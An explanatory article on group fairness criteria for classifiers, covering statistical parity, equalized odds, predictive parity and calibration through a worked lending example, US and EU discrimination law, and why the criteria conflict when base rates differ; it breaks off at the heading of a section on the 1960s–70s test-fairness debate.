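# Statistical parity and other group fairness criteria for classifiers, and why several of them cannot hold at once

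## What does a group fairness criterion compare?

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions that compare the results of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, between groups of people such as men and women. Banks, employers and courts increasingly use predictions from past data to decide who gets a loan, an interview or release before trial. A classifier can predict well on average and still make far more mistakes about one group than another. An auditor picks an ordinary statistic, calculates it separately for each group and compares the results. The criterion holds if they are equal. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls this calculation by group a "disaggregated analysis".

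Researchers have proposed dozens of group fairness criteria, which differ mainly in the statistic they equalize. Statistical parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in every group, equalized odds requires the same error rates, and calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of the outcome. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) reviews several proofs that these requirements conflict when the true outcome is more common in one group than in another, except in a few degenerate cases such as a perfect predictor.

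Group criteria compare only averages. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) set out in *Fairness Through Awareness*, instead requires a classifier to treat any two similar people similarly. Counterfactual fairness, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes it, is a causal notion that requires that a person would have received the same treatment had their protected attribute been different.

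### From a score to a decision

A binary classifier predicts which of two classes a case belongs to. In lending, let Y be the true outcome, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default, and let Ŷ be the classifier's prediction of Y. Nobody knows Y when the bank decides, so the classifier predicts it from what the bank does know, such as income and credit history. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups under comparison, such as sex or race, and a is any one of those groups.

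Most classifiers reach the guess in two steps. A model first turns the applicant's details into a score S, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that Y = 1. A rule then compares the score with a threshold t:

Ŷ = 1 if S ≥ t, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which everyone faces the same threshold. A lender could in principle set a separate threshold for each group instead.

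Real lending has cutoffs of this kind. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, used to require a credit score of at least 620 from borrowers whose applications went through its automated underwriting system. Lenders use that system for most of their loans, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). For applications created from November 16, 2025, Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) replaced that cutoff with one on the system's own assessment of credit risk.

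The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If lending to a defaulter and refusing a repayer are equally bad, the best rule is the one that makes the fewest mistakes, which approves anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds one half. But lending to a defaulter is worse, because the interest on a good loan is small next to the principal lost on a bad one. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) suppose for illustration that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. A loan is then profitable on average only if the probability of repayment p satisfies p > 6(1 − p), or p > 6/7 (about 0.86).

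### Four counts and six rates

Once the outcomes are known, each applicant falls into one of four boxes:

- True positive (TP): the bank lends and the person repays.
- False positive (FP): the bank lends and the person defaults.
- False negative (FN): the bank refuses someone who would have repaid.
- True negative (TN): the bank refuses someone who would have defaulted.

A fairness audit counts these within each group, whereas an ordinary evaluation counts them over the whole population. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) built *Aequitas*, an open-source audit toolkit, around this step. The user supplies predictions, outcomes and group labels, and the software returns each group's counts and the rates calculated from them.

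The literature relies almost entirely on six rates. In the table, n is the number of people in the group, so n = TP + FP + FN + TN, and the vertical bar "|" means "given that".

| Rate | Formula | From the counts | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | P(Y = 1 ∣ A = a) | (TP + FN) / n | Share of the group that would repay |
| Selection rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) | (TP + FP) / n | Share of the group that gets a loan |
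| True positive rate (TPR) | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) | TP / (TP + FN) | Of those who would repay, the share that gets a loan |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) | FP / (FP + TN) | Of those who would default, the share that gets a loan |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = a) | TP / (TP + FP) | Of those who get a loan, the share that repays |
| False omission rate (FOR) | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 0, A = a) | FN / (FN + TN) | Of those the bank refuses, the share that would have repaid |

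Some papers call the base rate "prevalence", the selection rate "acceptance rate", the TPR "recall" or "sensitivity", and the PPV "precision". Each rate also has a complement, equal to one minus the rate. The false negative rate, for instance, is 1 − TPR, so two groups with equal true positive rates also have equal false negative rates, and a separate criterion for those is unnecessary.

TPR and PPV are easy to mix up because both have true positives in the numerator, but their denominators differ. Among applicants who would repay, TPR is the fraction who get a loan, which is the figure a creditworthy applicant cares about. Among applicants who get a loan, PPV is the fraction who repay, which is closer to what the bank cares about.

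A lender cannot set TPR and FPR independently for a given score. If the lender lowers the threshold, it approves more repayers and more defaulters, so both rates rise, reaching 1 when it lends to everyone. Raising the threshold brings both down towards 0. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. A better score gives a higher curve, so the lender can approve more repayers while approving the same share of defaulters. Groups can have different curves for the same score.

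### Two groups of loan applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply for a loan, and 600 of the applicants in Group A and 300 in Group B would repay it. The bank's classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, so it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 480 | 240 |
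| False positives | 80 | 140 |
| False negatives | 120 | 60 |
| True negatives | 320 | 560 |
| Base rate | 600 / 1,000 = 0.60 | 300 / 1,000 = 0.30 |
| Selection rate | 560 / 1,000 = 0.56 | 380 / 1,000 = 0.38 |
| TPR | 480 / 600 = 0.80 | 240 / 300 = 0.80 |
| FPR | 80 / 400 = 0.20 | 140 / 700 = 0.20 |
| PPV | 480 / 560 = 0.857 | 240 / 380 = 0.632 |
| FOR | 120 / 440 = 0.273 | 60 / 620 = 0.097 |

Only the TPR and FPR are the same for both groups. Someone who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in either group, but the bank approves 56% of applicants from Group A and only 38% from Group B. One in seven of its loans to Group A goes bad, against more than one in three of its loans to Group B. Among rejected applicants, 27% of those from Group A would have repaid, compared with about 10% of those from Group B. Group B has the better complaint on the selection rate, and Group A on the false omission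 rate.

The mismatch comes from the base rates. Group B has 700 would-be defaulters to Group A's 400, so a 20% false positive rate yields 140 bad loans there and only 80 in Group A. The same 80% true positive rate meanwhile finds half as many good loans in Group B, since there are half as many repayers to find. The selection rate mixes the two error rates in proportions that the base rate p fixes:

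selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The selection rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for Group A and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 for Group B. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), which studies what happens to fairness measures when base rates change, makes the same distinction. TPR and FPR are each calculated only among people with a given true outcome, while the selection rate covers everyone and therefore changes with the base rate. PPV and FOR also change with the base rate.

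A classifier either meets a fairness criterion or does not, but most audits also measure how far it falls short. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this is the right approach because the concern behind each criterion grows with the size of the gap. The gap is usually measured as the difference between the groups' rates or as their ratio, and the two measures can give different rankings. In the lending example, the difference in PPV (0.226) is larger than the difference in FOR (0.176), but the ratio is larger for FOR. Group A's PPV is about 1.4 times Group B's, while its FOR is 2.8 times as high.

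Error rates also differ between groups in real data. Barocas and his co-authors used credit scores and later payment records that the Federal Reserve published for 174,047 people in four racial or ethnic groups. With thresholds set to maximize profit at the six-to-one cost ratio, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice the rate for Black borrowers.

### What a lender can actually count

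The example specifies how many refused applicants would have repaid, which no bank knows. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can observe whether a person would have repaid a loan they never received, a problem researchers call selective labels. In Group A, the bank would see 480 repaid loans, 80 defaults and 440 refusals, but it would not know that 120 of the refused applicants would have repaid and 320 would have defaulted. With the counts it has, the bank can compute each group's selection rate and PPV, but not the base rate, TPR, FPR or FOR, which all need the missing split. Anyone who reports those four for a lender has therefore either estimated them or assumed something about the refused applicants.

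Even for people who get credit, someone has to define repayment. Under the Federal Reserve's measure, a borrower had a bad outcome if, within a set period, they fell at least 90 days behind on an account or had a new collection account or public record item. A different definition would have changed every figure except the selection rate.

When a group is small, a gap in rates can also arise by chance. *Group Fairness Metrics* uses an invented set of hiring data in which only 22 non-binary applicants have the top test score. The model selects five of them, a rate of 0.23, and one more selection would have raised the rate to 0.27. Ferrara (2026) reports in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that standard audits often flag differences in small subgroups that are essentially noise, while their fixed cutoffs miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara proposes testing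 each gap with statistical methods that depend on the size of the group. The lending example has a thousand people in each group, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between PPVs of 0.857 and 0.632.

### When "positive" is bad news

In this vocabulary, "positive" means only the class labeled 1, which need not be the good outcome. Barocas and his co-authors warn that work on loan default often assigns 1 to the bad outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

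If the bank describes the same decisions as predictions of default, the 320 defaulters it refused in Group A become true positives, and the PPV becomes 320 / 440 = 0.727 for Group A and 560 / 620 = 0.903 for Group B. Group B now has the higher PPV, whereas Group A did under the first labelling, even though every applicant received the same decision. Readers therefore need to know what the 1 stands for when a classifier is said to have equal or unequal predictive values.

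What happens to the people who get a prediction of 1 also matters. In pretrial decisions, a prediction that someone will be arrested again can keep them in jail, so mistakes most directly hurt the false positives. *Case Study* (2020) describes a model that makes almost the same prediction for the opposite purpose. The Los Angeles City Attorney's office wanted to prepare social service plans in advance for people likely to face a new misdemeanor case. Of the 150 people with the highest predicted risk, 109 had a new case or jail booking within six months, a PPV of 0.73 in a population with a base rate of 4.4%. Because selection here brings help, the people who lose out are those the model missed. Saleiro and colleagues conclude that, as a general rule, audits should concentrate on false positives for punitive programmes and on false negatives for assistive ones.

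Some decisions do not fit either description. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) give the example of a medical treatment with severe side effects, which helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not. They note that using the standard rates implicitly assumes a positive decision is worth the same to both. Loans are a bit similar, because lending to someone who cannot repay may damage their credit record, as Mitchell and colleagues observe. The selection rate counts the 140 people in Group B who borrowed and defaulted as having received the favourable decision, though some of them may have been better off without the loan.

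## What does statistical parity require?

Statistical parity requires a classifier to select the same share of people from every group. For any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = b)

Under statistical parity, Ŷ is statistically independent of A, so many papers call the criterion independence. Others call it demographic parity. Knowing an applicant's group then doesn't help predict the bank's decision, or vice versa. The lending example fails both ways. The bank approves 56% of Group A and 38% of Group B, and although the groups applied in equal numbers, Group B received only 380 of the 940 loans, or about 40%.

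Dutch auditors often check parity by comparing a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that these shares match exactly when the selection rates are equal.

The true outcome Y appears nowhere in the definition. Most arguments for statistical parity, and most arguments against it, start from that omission.

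### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the difference between selection rates, which many papers write as ΔSP. Here it is 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18, so 180 more people in Group B would get loans if the bank approved that group at Group A's rate. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one is 0.38 / 0.56 = 0.68.

With more than two groups, an auditor reports the largest difference between any two groups' selection rates and the smallest ratio. In *Group Fairness Metrics*, a model built from invented hiring data selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, so the difference is 0.12 and the ratio is 0.48. Researchers commonly treat a difference under 0.1 as acceptable and a ratio under 0.8 as a warning, and Narla (2026) applies both conventions to eight audits in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. The hiring model narrowly fails the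 first convention and badly fails the second. Differences look small whenever selection is rare. If a firm hires 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference is 0.01, even though it hires men at twice the rate of women.

Some classifiers choose among several labels. The gap is then half the sum of the absolute differences, taken over every label k:

ΔSP = ½ Σₖ |P(Ŷ = k ∣ A = a) − P(Ŷ = k ∣ A = b)|

Suppose the bank could also offer a smaller loan than the applicant asked for, and decided as follows.

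| Decision | Group A | Group B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Smaller loan | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The differences add up to 0.40, so ΔSP is 0.20. The formula halves the sum because anyone missing from one row appears in another, so the sum counts each shift twice. With only two labels, the formula gives the plain difference again. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for models that classify the members of a social network.

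In the formal definition by Dwork and colleagues, a classifier satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if this halved sum is at most ε. They prove that the two groups' chances of landing in any set of outcomes then differ by no more than ε. In the table, the chance of getting any loan is 0.70 in Group A and 0.55 in Group B, a difference of 0.15, which is within the bound of 0.20. The formula ignores the order of the labels, however, so moving someone from a full loan to a refusal counts the same as moving them to a smaller loan.

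Parity can apply to the score S instead of the decision. In its strong form, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the lender approves equal shares of the two groups at any threshold. The weak form requires only equal average scores. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes that the strong form implies the weak one but not the reverse. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while in the other group half the people score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, but a lender with a threshold of 0.86 approves nobody from the first group and half of the second.

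An auditor can measure how far scores are from the strong form by comparing the groups' selection rates at every threshold and reporting the largest difference, which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The lending example gives rates at only one threshold, so the distance there is at least 0.18.

### Parity among similar applicants

A gap in overall selection rates may come from a difference between the groups that the decision-maker is entitled to consider. Conditional parity requires equal selection rates only among people who share the same value of some control feature W:

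P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a, W = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = b, W = w)

Suppose that 800 applicants in Group A and 400 in Group B have high incomes, and that in both groups the bank approves 65% of high-income applicants and 20% of the rest. It then approves 520 + 40 = 560 people in Group A and 260 + 120 = 380 in Group B. These are the same totals as in the lending example, so the overall gap is still 0.18, but the gap within each income band is zero.

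Comparing within bands can reverse a finding. In the textbook chapter's example, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall. Women had applied more often to the programmes that rejected most applicants, and the shortfall disappeared when men and women were compared within each programme. Controlling for a feature can also show that it explains little of the gap between the groups. In the invented hiring data, that gap is 0.04 among applicants with the lowest test score, 0.19 in the middle and 0.33 at the top.

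Whether a classifier satisfies conditional parity depends on which features are chosen for W. If Group B's incomes are low because employers discriminated against its members, a bank that controls for income can report no disparity while carrying that discrimination into its lending. Mitchell and colleagues show that if W is the true outcome Y, conditional parity becomes equalized odds. If W contains every recorded feature except the protected attribute, any model that does not use the protected attribute satisfies conditional parity automatically.

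### Why leave the outcomes out?

The practical argument for statistical parity is that an auditor can compute it from the bank's decisions alone, without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. Members of the public can often compute it too. Mitchell and colleagues observe that racial disparities in detention rates are more visible to the public than disparities in detention among people who would not have committed a crime.

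A second argument for statistical parity is that existing records can mislead. Police records show arrests, not crimes, so a group that the police watch more closely will look more criminal than it is. Credit files have a similar defect. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending, and a measure that counts only bank loans understates how often their members repay. Equalizing error rates does little to help if errors are measured against a skewed record. Even if the records are accurate, someone might object to relying on them because they believe the difference the records show is itself the product of injustice. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) accordingly recommends statistical parity where the labels are untrustworthy, and where everyone would prefer the same decision. College admission fits the second condition better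 than lending does, since a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it.

Statistical parity also detects disparities that arise through proxies, because it depends only on the model's decisions. If a lender deletes race from its data, a model may still be able to reconstruct it from postcodes and shopping habits. Dwork and colleagues, who are mostly critical of parity, acknowledge this advantage.

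They also describe a harm that parity would prevent but their own rule, treating similar people similarly, would not. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender shows a good offer to people with high scores and a worse one to people with low scores, so similar people see similar offers. If the lender wants to get rid of the minority, it can replace the worse offer with an openly hostile message, which drives away 90% of the minority but only 10% of its other customers.

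### The four-fifths rule and American law

American discrimination law has long used comparisons of selection rates. A practice that applies the same rule to everyone can be unlawful under the theory of disparate impact if it disadvantages one group much more than others, whatever the employer intended. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, the worker must first show that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by identifying an alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refused to adopt.

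The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, set a numerical threshold for the first step. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group. If the lending figures described hiring, Group B would need a rate of at least 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448, which would take 68 more hires.

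The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. The guidelines let agencies find adverse impact in smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, and discount larger gaps that are based on only a few people. Narla points out that the rule also does not extend to lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs discrimination by lenders, does not adopt it. A model with a ratio of 0.81 has therefore not passed a legal test, and *Group Fairness Metrics* warns against treating demographic parity as proof of compliance.

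New York City requires employers to disclose the ratio for software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must publish the results. These include an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the share of each group scoring above the whole sample's median replaces the selection rate. The law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.68 and go on using the tool, subject to other discrimination law. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, the shares selected can be very unequal even when equal shares of each group score above the median.

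Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has changed sharply since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order's stated policy is "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). About a month later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

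Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* reports that on June 4, 2026, the commission adopted a plan that gives disparate-impact claims the lowest possible priority and targets race- or sex-based quotas for enforcement. An employer that reached parity by reserving places for each group could therefore face a federal case. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes a June 9 Justice Department opinion that the EEOC's rules are unconstitutional to the extent that they allow liability for effects alone, without regard to likely intent. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports that the commission voted on June 30 to rescind its rule on voluntary affirmative action plans. The EEOC has also announced a vote to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that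 excluding everyone with a criminal record can have a disparate impact.

The EEOC has proposed withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had reached the White House for review by October 2026. The federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the commission says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

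Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provision, because executive orders and agency opinions cannot repeal a statute. Workers can bring their own suits, and HR Law Watch notes that state and local law also remains in force. According to the National Law Review, a large disparity in selection rates that the employer cannot explain can also serve as circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC still pursues. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for such disparities even if the guidelines disappear.

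European Union law also covers unintended discriminatory effects, which fall under indirect discrimination, but its directives contain no equivalent of the 80% figure. They prohibit an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. Statistics are one way to show the disadvantage, and courts decide case by case whether it is serious enough.

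### What parity lets through

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples in which a classifier satisfies statistical parity and still treats people badly. The best known is what they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their failure will justify excluding the group later. If the bank keeps its 560 approvals in Group A and approves 560 people in Group B by lottery, both selection rates are 0.56, so the difference is zero and the ratio is 1. But about 168 of the Group B borrowers repay and 392 default, a default rate of 70% against 14% in Group A. A manager who looked only at the repayment record would conclude that lending to Group B had been a mistake.

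The bank may do this without intending to, because it knows more about the applicants it is used to serving and chooses them more carefully. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls this weakness laziness. Dwork and colleagues report a similar case in recruitment, in which firms under audit made sure to interview enough minority candidates but took less care to invite the strongest ones.

In their next example, an employer makes an honest mistake. The most talented students in one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the other group the pattern is reversed. The employer recruits equal shares of both groups from finance, so it hires the less talented students from the first group and the most talented from the second. The harm comes from ignoring group membership, since an employer that knew about the difference would have recruited the first group from engineering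 and the second from finance.

The last example works because parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser can show an ad to equal shares of two groups while choosing people in the first who are likely to want the product and people in the second who are not. Nearly everyone who clicks will then come from the first group. Similarly, a bank could raise Group B's approval rate to Group A's while rejecting all of Group B's younger applicants.

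In these cases parity is too weak. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) makes this criticism and also argues that parity is too strong, because it can rule out a perfect classifier. Suppose the bank could lend to exactly the people who would repay. It would approve 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B. The difference would be 0.30 and the ratio 0.50, both worse than those of its current, imperfect classifier. To satisfy parity, it would have to refuse people in Group A who would repay, lend to people in Group B who would default, or both. Whenever base rates differ, a perfect classifier's approval rates differ by the same amount, so it fails statistical parity.

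### What the criterion was for

Defenders of parity can reply that it was never meant to certify accuracy. Its definition doesn't include outcomes, so it cannot reveal whether a lender chooses badly, just as an accuracy figure cannot reveal whether a lender excludes a group. To rule out the lottery, an auditor also has to check repayments, which the bank observes for the loans it makes. Only 300 people in Group B would repay, so even perfect selection of 560 borrowers gives a positive predictive value of 300 / 560 = 0.54. The lottery's 0.30 is poor compared with 0.54, but a value below Group A's 0.857 does not by itself show that the bank chose badly.

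Defenders of parity can reply that a perfect classifier is perfect only at matching the recorded outcomes, and distrust of those outcomes was a main reason for choosing parity. This reply works for biased arrest data. It works less well for loan repayment, where the record may be incomplete but a default is a real event that costs the bank money and may hurt the borrower.

Disparate-impact law fits the modest reading of parity, because a low ratio opens an inquiry in which the employer can still justify its practice. Training a model to satisfy parity requires the stronger premise that the difference in recorded outcomes should not affect decisions at all, and people who agree that a gap deserves an explanation may well reject that premise. For those who accept it, Dwork and colleagues proposed a compromise called fair affirmative action. Their method matches members of the disadvantaged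 group to members of the other group, keeping the matched people as similar as possible, and gives each person roughly the treatment of their matches. This equalizes selection rates while still treating similar people within the disadvantaged group similarly, which rules out deliberately choosing its weakest members.

Bargh and colleagues address a more routine problem, that auditors read too much into the result of a parity check. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends the check in its framework for risk profiling, the use of profiles to choose people for closer investigation, but the framework does not explicitly mention error rates. Bargh and colleagues advise looking at base rates first. In their hypothetical example, 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers apply for mortgages, and 33% of the experienced workers and 10% of the young workers would repay on time.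 A classifier satisfies parity by putting forward 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each group who would repay. But among those who would not repay, it puts forward 10% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young workers. Conversely, the lending example has a parity gap of 0.18 but identical error rates. Parity and equal error rates can hold together when base rates are equal, but when they differ, a classifier that predicts better than chance cannot satisfy both.

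An auditor with reliable outcomes for everyone could calculate the error rates directly, so parity is most useful when those outcomes are missing, which is also when the advice is hardest to follow. A lender or an agency can get some of the missing information by approving or investigating everyone in a small random sample from each group, whatever their scores, and using the results to estimate the two base rates.

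## What do the criteria that use true outcomes require?

An auditor who knows the true outcomes can compare the predictions received by people with the same outcome, such as everyone who would repay a loan. Equalized odds, equal opportunity and class balance use this comparison. Predictive parity, sufficiency and calibration instead compare the outcomes of people who received the same prediction, such as everyone who got a loan. Mitchell and colleagues associate the comparison by outcome with the people being judged and the comparison by prediction with the decision-maker, who knows only the prediction when deciding.

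### Comparing people with the same outcome

Suppose the bank refused 40% of the people in Group B who would repay and only 20% of those in Group A. A creditworthy person in Group B could fairly complain. Equalized odds rules out this gap, and the matching gap among people who would default. It requires, for y = 1 and for y = 0,

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = b)

The formula requires equal true positive rates when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. In the lending example, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, so the bank's classifier meets equalized odds, although it fails statistical parity.

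The name "equalized odds" comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who defined the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as independence of Ŷ and A given Y. Other papers call it separation or error rate balance. One of their reasons for preferring it to statistical parity was that a perfect classifier always satisfies it. Another was that it gives lenders a reason to collect better data on groups they predict badly. A bank with little data on Group B will predict badly for that group, and under equalized odds it cannot keep better error rates for Group A than it can reach for Group B.

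Equalized odds also rules out the lottery that satisfied statistical parity. Approving 560 people in Group B at random gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 0.56 each, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in Group A. But a bank that approved people at random in both groups, with the same probability, would satisfy equalized odds, so the criterion does not guarantee accurate predictions.

Equal opportunity keeps only the half of the formula with y = 1:

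P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = b)

The usual measure of how far a classifier departs from equal opportunity is ΔEO, the absolute difference between the two groups' true positive rates. In the lending example, ΔEO is zero, and it would stay zero even if the bank's false positive rate in Group B rose to 0.5, which would increase bad loans there from 140 to 350. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan. In pretrial detention, the people wrongly classified as positive bear the harm, and equal opportunity does not protect them because it does not constrain false positive rates.

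Both criteria extend to scores. A score satisfies equalized odds if, among people with the same outcome, it has the same distribution in every group, and any single threshold then gives equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a weaker condition that compares only averages. Balance for the positive class requires

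E(S ∣ Y = 1, A = a) = E(S ∣ Y = 1, A = b)

where E stands for the average. Balance for the negative class is the same with Y = 0. The complaint here is that people who go on to behave alike get different scores on average. If one group's law-abiding defendants receive higher risk scores than another's, Kleinberg and colleagues note, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

To check class balance in the lending example, we need the scores behind the decisions. Suppose the score takes four values and the bank approves anyone who scores 0.5 or above.

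| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 480 | 432 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 48 | 340 | 204 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 200 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 420 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 300 |

These scores produce the same decisions as before, 560 approvals in Group A and 380 in Group B, with the same error rates. But repayers average 0.756 in Group A and 0.576 in Group B, and defaulters average 0.366 and 0.182, so the scores fail both balance conditions. Most repayers in Group A score 0.9 and most in Group B score 0.6, which doesn't affect decisions while both scores earn a loan. At the 6/7 threshold that goes with six-to-one costs, only applicants who score 0.9 are approved. The true positive rate is then 432 / 600 = 0.72 in Group A and 36 / 300 = 0.12 in Group B, so satisfying equalized odds at one threshold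 doesn't guarantee satisfying it at another.

### Comparing people with the same prediction

A bank manager may have a different worry, that loans to one group go bad more often than loans to the other. Predictive parity requires the same repayment rate among the approved:

P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = b)

The lending example fails predictive parity, with a positive predictive value of 0.857 in Group A and 0.632 in Group B. Group A may object too, because its approved members' much higher repayment rate may mean that the bank held them to a stricter standard. Economists call this kind of comparison of repayment rates among approved applicants an outcome test.

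Predictive parity applies only to the people the bank approved. Sufficiency also applies to those it refused, and for a yes-or-no decision it requires both equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates. The bank fails the second requirement too, since 27% of the people it refused in Group A would have repaid, compared with 10% in Group B.

For a score, sufficiency is a condition at each value s:

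P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A = b)

Without calibration, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. If 70% of people with a score of 0.6 repaid their loans in Group A but only 50% did in Group B, the lender would have an incentive to read the score differently depending on the applicant's group, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out.

Sufficiency doesn't require the score to be a probability. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, write the shared repayment rate as f(s), which can be any function of the score. A credit score of 620 is fine if it goes with the same repayment rate in every group. Calibration within groups is the special case f(s) = s:

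P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A = a) = s

Replacing each score s with f(s) turns any sufficient score into a calibrated one. However, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "calibration" for what others call sufficiency.

The score in the table is calibrated within groups. For example, in each group, 90% of the people who score 0.9 repay (432 of 480 in Group A and 36 of 40 in Group B). Models are often calibrated within groups without special effort. Mitchell and colleagues, citing Barocas and his co-authors, explain that a flexible model with enough good data will come close to this even without the protected attribute, if the other features predict that attribute well.

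A score can also be calibrated within groups while ignoring all differences between applicants in the same group. Suppose the bank gives everyone in Group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in Group B a score of 0.3, the two base rates. The score is perfectly calibrated within groups, but with a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves all of Group A and rejects all of Group B, including the 300 people in Group B who would repay.

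### Why a calibrated score can fail predictive parity

It seems odd that a score can mean the same thing in both groups while the loans based on it do not perform equally. Chouldechova's explanation is that the two groups' scores have different distributions. A decision to lend lumps together everyone above the threshold, so the positive predictive value is an average over all of their scores:

Group A: (480 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.6) / 560 = 0.857

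Group B: (40 × 0.9 + 340 × 0.6) / 380 = 0.632

About 86% of the approved applicants in Group A have the top score, compared with 11% in Group B. Nothing is wrong with the score in either group. The only exception that holds regardless of the distributions is a score with two values, one on each side of the threshold, because then everyone on the same side has the same score.

This weakens the outcome test, because the average repayment rate among approved borrowers reveals little about the threshold the bank used. Group A's approved borrowers are safer on average, even though the bank used one threshold for everyone and the riskiest person it approved in each group had the same 0.6 chance of repaying. If the bank raises the threshold to 6/7, positive predictive value becomes 0.9 in both groups and predictive parity holds, but the true positive rates are then 0.72 and 0.12, as calculated above.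 No threshold for this score gives both equalized odds and predictive parity.

### The test-fairness debate of the 1960s and 1970s

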